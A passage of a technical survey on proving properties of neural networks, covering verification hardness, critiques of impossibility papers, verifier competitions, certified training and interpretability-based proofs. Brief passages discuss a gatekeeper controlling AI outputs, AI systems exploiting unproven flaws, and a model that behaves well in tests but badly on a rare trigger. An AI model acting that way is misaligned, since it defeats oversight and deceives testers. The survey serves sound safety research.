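$$y = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

This gives 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, so an input that produces the output $n$ solves the puzzle. Deciding whether such an input exists is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

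The published proof had a mistake. Network inputs can be fractions, so Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1. These neurons compute $\max(0,\epsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\epsilon)$ for a small $\epsilon$, and the result has to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. But $x=0.5$ gives 0, so that input is allowed. A puzzle with two clauses, one listing "$x$ is true" three times and the other "$x$ is false" three times, has no solution, yet at $x=0.5$ the network counts both clauses as satisfied.

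Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this half of the proof. They also filled a gap in the other half, where Katz and colleagues had used the input as the certificate without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, because fixing that pattern leaves only a linear problem, which computers can solve quickly. The NP-completeness result therefore holds, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs stays below some constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

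A safety proof has to show that no input leads to a forbidden output. A violation has a short certificate, which is the input that causes it. But if NP differs from coNP, as most complexity theorists believe, no certificate format can be short for every safe network. This limits certificates more directly than the difficulty of finding them does, because for some safe networks even a prover with unlimited computing power would have no short certificate to submit.

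These are worst-case results, however, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and their solver never had to split on most of the ReLUs. Proving local robustness for one input took 14,560 seconds (about four hours), but only 6 seconds when the permitted change to the input was a tenth as large.

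### Broader impossibility claims

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable at once. A sound procedure certifies only aligned systems, up to a stated tolerance. A general one certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover every possible input. A tractable one finishes in time polynomial in the size of the model.

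If NP-complete problems have no fast solution and the alignment specification can include linear constraints like those above, no fast, sound procedure can certify every aligned system, because it would have to answer correctly for every network. An admission rule can drop the requirement to certify every aligned system and still demand proofs that cover every input. Agarwal accepts in a remark that tolerating some wrongful refusals makes verification possible again. Even so, the paper lists "Safe for all inputs" among the claims that fail because verification is intractable. The original valve network is a counterexample, since its three-row table proves the output range for every real-number input.

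Agarwal also claims that three independent barriers stand behind the trilemma, but the proofs for two of them don't work. One contradicts itself by requiring alignment to depend only on the function a model computes, while also requiring two models that compute the same function, one aligned and the other not. Part of the evidence is an experiment with agents trained on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level. The agents learned to run to the end and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. An agent that sought the coin would behave the same way in training but differently when the coin was elsewhere, so the two compute different functions. The other proof assumes that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, but some verifiers read the weights and cover infinitely many inputs with one argument.

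Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from a different classical result. Kolmogorov complexity measures how hard a string $x$ is to describe. Among all the programs that print $x$, the shortest has length $K(x)$. Hasan takes $x$ to be a record of one input, the system's output and the policy, and writes $P(x)$ for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem is that a sound formal theory cannot prove any statement of the form

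$$P(x)\ \text{ and }\ K(x)>n$$

once $n$ is large enough. If it could, a short program could go through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the $x$ in question. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes about 20 bits when $n$ is a million. So $x$ would have a short description after all, contradicting $K(x)>n$.

This is essentially a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, with $P(x)$ added. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant records above a certain complexity, but this doesn't follow, because one can prove that a record complies without proving that it is complex. Suppose each record is a camera image followed by one bit, with 1 meaning "brake", and the policy requires the car to brake. Half of all records comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant records are plentiful. A checker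 that reads the last bit certifies every compliant record, however complex the image. Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output as a remedy, but if the conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that five mathematical proofs confirm it is logically impossible to make AI perfectly safe through machine learning. One of the five correctly shows that verifying perfect safety can be hard. It considers a model that takes $m$ bits as input and behaves unsafely wherever a given logical formula is false. Proving the model perfectly safe then means proving that the formula is always true, which is a standard hard problem. Yao also claims that the problem stays just as hard if we tolerate an error rate of one in a billion, but the proof only covers tolerances below $2^{-m}$, the share of a single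 input among all possible ones. For models with 30 or more input bits, $2^{-m}$ is less than one in a billion, so the proof does not cover that tolerance.

Another of Yao's proofs is meant to show that safe networks have measure zero, so that randomly chosen weights have no chance of being safe, but the proof contradicts itself. Yao states that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. If so, a network with some margin to spare stays safe under any small enough change to its weights, and the safe networks around it have positive measure. For the valve network with inputs from 0 to 3, the output stays between 0 and 1 for every $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 combined with every $b$ between $-0.6$ and $-0.4$. Yao also reports drawing 50,000 linear policies at random and finding that 186 of them (0.372%) were below the chosen hazard threshold. Safe policies were rare in this experiment,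 but if they had measure zero, random draws would almost surely have found none.

Yao argues more convincingly that nobody can write a complete specification for a rule such as "don't manipulate humans", but this is unrelated to how hard it is to verify the properties people can state.

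## What can be proved about a trained network today?

Programs called verifiers regularly prove properties of real networks, despite the worst-case hardness results. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the outputs. It then proves the claim, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. Most verifiers first compute bounds that hold for many patterns of active and inactive ReLUs at once, and consider cases separately only where those bounds are too loose.

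### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Consider this network for inputs from 0.4 to 0.6, with the claim that $y$ is at most 0.3:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$$

Bound propagation pushes the whole range of inputs through the network, one operation at a time. If $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then $2x-1$ lies between $-0.2$ and 0.2, and so does $1-2x$. After the ReLU, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 0.2. Adding the two outputs gives a $y$ between 0 and 0.4, which is a correct bound but doesn't prove the claim.

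The true maximum is 0.2. The intervals give a higher bound because they treat the neurons as independent. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only at $x=0.6$ and the second only at $x=0.4$, so no input makes both reach 0.2.

Branch and bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Suppose the verifier splits the range at 0.5. On the lower half, $2x-1$ is never positive, so the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 0.2. On the upper half, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 0.2. This proves the claim, since $y$ is at most 0.2 on both halves. If the bound on one half were still too loose, the verifier would split that half again. Verifiers also test individual inputs to look for counterexamples. The input 0.4, for example, would refute the claim that $y$ is at most 0.1.

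Splitting the input range works well for one input but not for 3,072, the number of colour values in a small image. Verifiers for image networks therefore often split on neurons, treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. For a ReLU network, this eventually settles every question if we ignore rounding, but it can take exponential time. A verifier that propagates bounds without splitting is much faster and still sound, but it fails to prove some true claims. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe this as a trade-off between speed and precision, since tighter bounds take longer to compute.

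### Lines instead of intervals

The most successful verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1,

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example $l=-0.2$ and $u=0.2$, so the upper line is $0.5z+0.1$. Putting it in for both neurons gives

$$y\le 0.5(2x-1)+0.1+0.5(1-2x)+0.1=0.2$$

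The terms with $x$ cancel, and the claim follows without any split. Unlike the intervals, the lines preserve the fact that one neuron's input falls as the other's rises.

The CROWN family of methods uses this idea. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises these methods. The lower bound depends on the choice of $\alpha$. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, we only learn that $y\ge 2x-1$, which could be as low as $-0.2$. With equal slopes we get $y\ge 0$, which is exact. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and β-CROWN adds the conditions from each split to the same calculation. Later versions tighten the bounds with further constraints and handle functions other than ReLU. Most of this runs on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once.

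*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) preserves the connection between neurons in another way. It uses zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If $x=0.5+0.1e$, with $e$ between $-1$ and 1, the neurons receive $0.2e$ and $-0.2e$, and the verifier tracks the same $e$ in both.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

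Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, turns a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove. It does this by making neurons that previously stayed active or stayed inactive switch between the two states.

Certified training instead changes the network to make it easier to certify. In its simplest form, the developer propagates intervals around each training example and trains the network to reduce the worst error those intervals allow, rather than the error on the example itself. For the network above, training would penalise the loose bound of 0.4 and tend to shrink the weights until the bound came down. The network would then be easier to certify, but less accurate if it was meant to compute $|2x-1|$. Singh and colleagues mention the extreme case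 of a classifier that gives every input the same class, which is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a recent method of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier could also prove that the answer stayed correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 of its 255 levels. When Kaulen trained the same design to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of these images correctly. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues say they think this loss of accuracy limits the use of certified training in practice.

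Some of the shortfall comes from the verifier rather than the network. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier certified only 60.3% of images for it. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 14.3% of the wider network's images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If all those unresolved images were robust, the wider network would be robust on more images than the narrower one. An admission rule based on certified accuracy could therefore favour the worse network because it is quicker to check.

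### Randomised smoothing

Another approach doesn't look at the weights at all. Take any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, that adds random noise to the input, runs $f$, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. The noise on each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if $f$ returns the top class with probability at least $p$ under this noise, and $p$ is above one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every input within the distance

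$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. This works because when the input shifts slightly, the old and new clouds of noisy copies mostly overlap, so a class with a large majority before the shift keeps its majority after it.

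The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.16 lets an attacker change every value by about 5 levels out of 255, or change a single value from one extreme to the other.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the developer has to estimate it by sampling. Suppose 688 noisy copies of an image all get the same class. If the true probability were below 0.99, the chance of this agreement would be less than $0.99^{688}$, or about 0.1%. The developer can therefore claim the radius of 1.16 with 99.9% confidence. The formula is proved, but its input is a statistical estimate, so a few certificates may be false if a developer issues thousands of them. Extra samples extend the radius slowly, and even 100,000 copies in full agreement would only raise it to about 1.9.

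The proof works for $f$ of any size, though a larger $f$ takes more compute to run. However, the guarantee applies to $g$, so the developer has to deploy $g$, which runs $f$ many times per answer. The classifier also has to recognise very noisy images, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The standard test case for deterministic verifiers is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues tested their solver in 2017. It consists of 45 networks, each with about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

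One of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This covers a range of distances and speeds, not only inputs close to those of one recorded flight. Such properties can be written because each input has a physical meaning. Singh and colleagues point out that they are much harder to formulate for images and text, since a single pixel value, for example, means nothing by itself.

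The first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 claims to check. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per claim. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The best verifier needed about two seconds for many of the proofs.

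### The 2026 competition

Those results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run all verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 benchmarks contained 3,373 questions, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI system Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

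Nearly a third of the questions concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%. Its results also varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
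| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network has a perfect score, but on only 18 questions, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel. The size of the region of allowed inputs can matter as much as the size of the network. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved that 93 of 100 classifications of indoor scenes would not change if the camera moved, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

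At the other extreme, each question in a benchmark of small controllers covered every state in a bounded space. These networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The winner settled all 12 questions, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six.

The 94% figure is not the chance of verifying a network picked at random, because the people who propose benchmarks adjust them to be hard but not hopeless. For CIFAR-100, for example, they left out images that plain CROWN could already verify.

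Some claims are also counted as "proved" without a proof. SobolBox, one of the thirteen tools, samples many inputs and reports that a claim holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, but the tool still earned points for 115 of them on ACAS Xu. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they penalise a wrong "holds" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

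The results on vision transformers are also doubtful. The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so wrong answers of "holds" would probably have gone unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. It may still have a better method for these networks. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that a separate checker could verify, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

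### Proofs about transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because they multiply computed values together and contain several other curved functions. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The 123 proofs show that an image's classification doesn't change if every colour value moves by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

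The sentence classifiers are closer to a safety application. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the designers produced variants with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turned each variant into a vector, which the designers reduced to 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the reduced vectors. The claim is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

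The winner refuted 61% of these claims, but each counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers every variant inside the box, but not a new paraphrase that falls outside it. The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to all of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method is meant to certify that the model's most probable next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. Bounding all 50,257 possible tokens would take too much computation, so the method works with a smaller set. It approximates the model by its slopes at the original prompt and adds an error margin multiplied by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 left no false certificates in 450 test cases on GPT-2 and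 a small BERT model, but lowered the share certified for changes within a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

The factor was chosen because it passed tests, which does not prove soundness, so these results are somewhere between a certificate and a good estimate. The radius is also very small. Vectors for different tokens normally lie much further apart than 0.002, so the region around a prompt probably contains no other wording.

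By contrast, Wadhwa and colleagues' program BEAVER can give deterministic bounds for much larger models because it bounds one prompt at a time rather than a region of inputs. Model size affects only the running time, but the interval for one prompt gives no information about the same prompt with a comma removed.

### Confidence bounds over prompts

Researchers can make guarantees about a large model's behavior on many prompts at once only by bounding its failure rate statistically, using prompts drawn at random from a chosen distribution. This works for a model of any size, and the tester doesn't need the weights. The bound holds with a stated confidence and only for that distribution, so it limits how often random users come across a bad prompt but not how often an attacker can use one. A deterministic proof over a region of prompts would rule out every bad prompt in that region.

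*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for random changes to the input. With a stated probability, it limits how far the model's output moves on a set of inputs. One part of the limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of inputs, so squaring that number increases this part by at most about 41%. It also grows in proportion to the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. The theorem takes that constant as given, and proving a useful value for it in a large model would itself be a hard verification problem.

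### Are large models' weights too much to reason about?

Dolcetti and colleagues contrast the small networks that researchers verify with language models that can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, so 500 billion parameters serves here as a round number. That is about 3,600 times the size of VGG-16, 4,000 times the size of GPT-2, and more than six million times the size of the larger vision transformer in the competition. It is also around a hundred million times the size of the largest networks covered by proofs built entirely inside a proof assistant, which have only a few thousand weights, according to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues in *Vehicle*. VGG-16 entered the competition in 2022 and was still its largest network in 2026, so the size gap doesn't seem to be closing, even though verifiers have become much faster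 on small networks.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a developer of widely used testing software, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". He thinks even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to prove anything useful about it with formal verification tools. He added that many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, which can make their conclusions irrelevant to the program that runs. He supports formal verification as one method among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

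Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably Safe Systems*, replied that researchers have verified many properties of simpler networks, but he agreed that the approach probably isn't practical for transformers. He would instead require the AI to submit each solution with a proof that it meets a specification, however the AI computed it. A gatekeeper, a simple program between the AI and the outside world, would check the proof and block any solution that fails. For DNA synthesis, Omohundro suggests that the machine should make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved as safe. This would block new pathogens, but it would also block every harmless new sequence until the board approved it.

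Omohundro also argues that a complex system without a safety proof very likely has flaws, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit them. That may well be true, and it is a reason to want proofs about large models, but it doesn't make those proofs easier to find.

The two largely agree about the weights themselves, and the results from 2025 and 2026 mostly support them. Nobody in this work has proved a useful property of a frontier-sized language model over a broad range of prompts by bounding what its weights compute. Hatfield-Dodds's argument is weaker against claims that don't depend on most of the weights, such as a bound on the responses to one prompt, or an output range that a simple final layer enforces. Gatekeepers make such claims possible for individual actions, as long as someone can specify which actions are acceptable. For example, someone could draw up a list of approved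 DNA sequences, but not a similar list of good answers to a worried patient.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) divides the work in the same way. It defines 22 types of certificate in the proof assistant Lean for the ordinary, predictable computations around a language model, and leaves the model itself outside the proof. Of the 46 definitions and theorems audited by the project, 17 need no axioms. The other 29 rely on Lean's standard axioms together with openly declared assumptions, including some that a machine-learning model or a person has judged something correctly.

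## Does understanding a network's internals make proofs shorter?

The verifiers described so far bound a network neuron by neuron, without using any information about what the neurons do. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm the network runs. They look for parts with a recognisable job, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, and test their ideas by changing or removing those parts.

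In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed using explanations of a network's internals to shorten proofs about its performance. For example, if a network can be shown to ignore the order of its inputs, a proof needs to cover each combination only once. They also proposed using proofs to grade explanations. A good explanation should allow a proof that is short and gives a tight bound, while a poor one should allow only one or the other.

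The proof can be checked without assuming that the explanation is correct. Gross and colleagues first prove a general theorem that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any model of the given type. They then run the program on one model's weights. A program based on a wrong explanation gives weak bounds, but they are still valid.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, and on average the models were right for 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

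An attention head divides its attention among the numbers in the list and passes on information from each in proportion to its share. In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4 on average. In the list 7, 41, 12, 40, the 41 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and the 40 gets nearly all the rest. The copying step raises each number's score roughly in proportion to its share, so 41 gets the highest score. The margin is smaller for the list 40, 40, 40, 41, where the single 41 gets 53% of the attention and the three 40s together get 47%. A "direct path" from the last number to the output also affects the scores slightly.

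The brute-force proof runs the model on every list without using any of this. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion.

A much shorter proof uses the way attention mixes information. Take a list with largest number $m$, last number $q$ and two others, $a$ and $b$, and ask whether the model scores $m$ above some wrong answer. Multiply the lead of $m$ by the total attention before it is scaled to add up to 1. Leaving aside small effects of position, the result is a sum with one term per number:

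$$S(a,b)=\text{terms for } m \text{ and } q + t(a)+t(b)$$

The model prefers $m$ if $S$ is positive. Since $S(a,b)$ is the average of $S(a,a)$ and $S(b,b)$, it is positive whenever both of those are. The checker can therefore skip lists with four different numbers and look only at those made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most $64^3$ (about 262,000) such combinations, and for each one the proof assumes the least favourable order. This "cubic" proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

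A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it must use more of the explanation of how the model works. The attention that a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the list, so a single rising column of scores can replace most of a 64-by-64 table. Numbers well below the maximum receive very little attention, so the proof can treat them as a group and assume that the model copies whichever does the most damage. It can also use a single worst-case bound for the direct path instead of looking up its effect for every pair. Gross and colleagues combined such shortcuts in 100 ways, for a total of 102 strategies including the brute-force and cubic proofs. Their best sub-cubic proof takes about $2^{21}$ operations and proves that the model's accuracy is at least 70.2%.

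Small details can greatly change how much these proofs establish. Suppose two contributions to a score are 0 and 10 for one number, and 10 and 0 for another. The total is 10 in both cases, but adding the separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average of one contribution into the other before taking minimums. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof takes about as much computation but proves a bound of only 34.9%.

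| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic with a cheaper bound on attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The last column counts the free quantities you would still need to measure to describe the model's behavior fully, assuming the explanation has the right structure. For brute force, these are the scores of all 64 answers on all $64^4$ lists.

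At this size, the step from cubic to sub-cubic isn't worthwhile, since it only reduces an already small calculation by a factor of 16. The savings matter more as models grow. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 64, so there are about $10^{18}$ lists of ten numbers, while the computation needed for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the list's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even the cubic proof would have to go through about $10^{15}$ combinations, and a quadratic one about $10^{10}$.

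The bounds also tested the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention scores more closely matched the single rising column. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they knew that the head copies but not how its matrices produce the copying.

### Small errors in the worst combination

No explanation fits the weights exactly. What remains after subtracting the explained pattern looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for it.

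Suppose there are 10,000 leftover errors of size 0.01 in a score. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and add up to about 1, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 100. When the right answer leads by 5, the model is almost certainly right, but a proof must rule out the second case. Without a reason why the errors cancel, the proof has to allow for the full 100. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason.

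Gross and colleagues had trouble bounding approximation error within a single layer. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and approximating the finished table introduces only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound useless. Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem but takes more computation.

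In a deeper network, ReLUs and other nonlinear functions sit between the matrices, so the matrices can't simply be multiplied together. If the error can grow tenfold at each layer in the worst case, ten layers allow it to grow ten billion times, even if it hardly grows in practice. Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless" and speculate that there is often no short explanation for why they don't build up, though they have not shown this for deep networks. If they are right, better interpretability would not be enough to make proofs short, because a proof must also bound the errors that the explanation leaves out.

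### Permutations, clock arithmetic and image circuits

Later researchers applied the idea to networks with more complicated mechanisms. Two teams had already published different explanations of how trained networks combine permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to resolve the difference with proofs. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on the 120 permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 pairs to combine.

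One earlier explanation was that each neuron responds almost identically to all permutations within certain families. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues based a proof on this, but it could not guarantee an accuracy above zero for any of the networks. The observation was correct but did not constrain the weights enough. Their own explanation describes an idealised network in which an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. Because of this symmetry, a single run of the idealised network covers all 14,400 pairs. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones, and counts the pairs for which that difference is too small to change the answer.

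This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and nothing useful for about half. Many of the networks it failed on didn't follow the explanation. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues warn against reading too much into a weak bound, because whoever turns an explanation into a proof may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

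Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising. Jaburi helped develop some of these proofs, so the assessment is not independent. Still, a proof of accuracy is a harder test of an explanation than whether it sounds plausible.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59, so that 50 plus 20 gives 11. Earlier work had left the middle of these networks, a layer of 512 neurons, unexplained. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

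$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is an integer multiple of $2\pi/59$. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Its ReLU sets the rectangle's height and its weights set the width.

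The curve's slope is bounded, which limits the error of each rectangle for any $a$, $b$ and $c$. One pass over the neurons therefore covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs. For the main model, the proved limit on the relative error was between 48% and 70%, depending on $k$, while the true error was 3% to 5%. In 100 of the 151 models that Yip and colleagues trained, the neurons' input and output frequencies matched as the explanation requires. The result bounds the neurons' error in approximating the integral, but does not bound the network's accuracy.

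Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, work in the opposite direction and use a general-purpose verifier to prove an explanation. Their explanations are circuits, parts of a network that supposedly produce a given behavior on their own. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing outputs on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs differ by at most $\delta$ throughout a region around each chosen input. They then remove components as long as the proof succeeds.

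Even this search may not find the smallest circuit. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so a search that tries one removal at a time would keep them. Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on standard vision models from the verification literature. The resulting circuits had much stronger guarantees than those found by sampling, which could stop agreeing with the full network after even tiny changes to the input.

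This doesn't shorten the first proof, since the verifier must handle both the network and the circuit. It could shorten later proofs, because if the circuit meets an output limit by a margin of more than $\delta$ throughout the region, the full network meets it there too.

The networks for which Gross, Wu, Yip and their colleagues obtained proofs all do arithmetic or combine permutations, and they are at least hundreds of times smaller than GPT-2. The zonotope method described earlier works on GPT-2 but has no proof of soundness.

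### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around structureless errors might be to reason about the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, has been developing this idea under the name "heuristic arguments". These arguments rest on the presumption that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason for a connection. For the 10,000 errors above, this would give an estimated total of about 1 without requiring a proof that they don't all point the same way. A heuristic argument could therefore be much shorter than a proof.

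ARC hopes to use such arguments to estimate the probability of a catastrophe:

$$P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $D$ is the distribution of its inputs, and $C$ is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose the detector fires only if three conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million probability. If the conditions are independent, the probability $P$ of a catastrophic output is about $10^{-18}$. Random testing would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see one catastrophe, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

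The heuristic estimate can be far too low if the three conditions are not independent. Suppose a hidden cause makes all three hold together once in ten million inputs. Each condition can still have a probability of one in a million, but the true risk is at least $10^{-7}$, a hundred billion times the estimate. A proof would have had to rule out such a cause. A checker could confirm that someone had calculated the heuristic estimate correctly, but not that the estimate was close to the truth, so it would not be a certificate for the risk itself. A model that behaves well in tests but badly on a rare signal is a case where the conditions might be connected.

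ARC accepts that individual heuristic arguments can fail. Its researchers believe that whenever one does, there is a structural reason, and that an estimator given this reason as advice can correct the mistake. The advice might be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, as long as an algorithm can use it. It may be hard to find in a trained network, because someone could in principle scramble the weights so thoroughly that no efficient inspection would reveal how the network works. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it forms, which it thinks might take about as much computation as the training itself.

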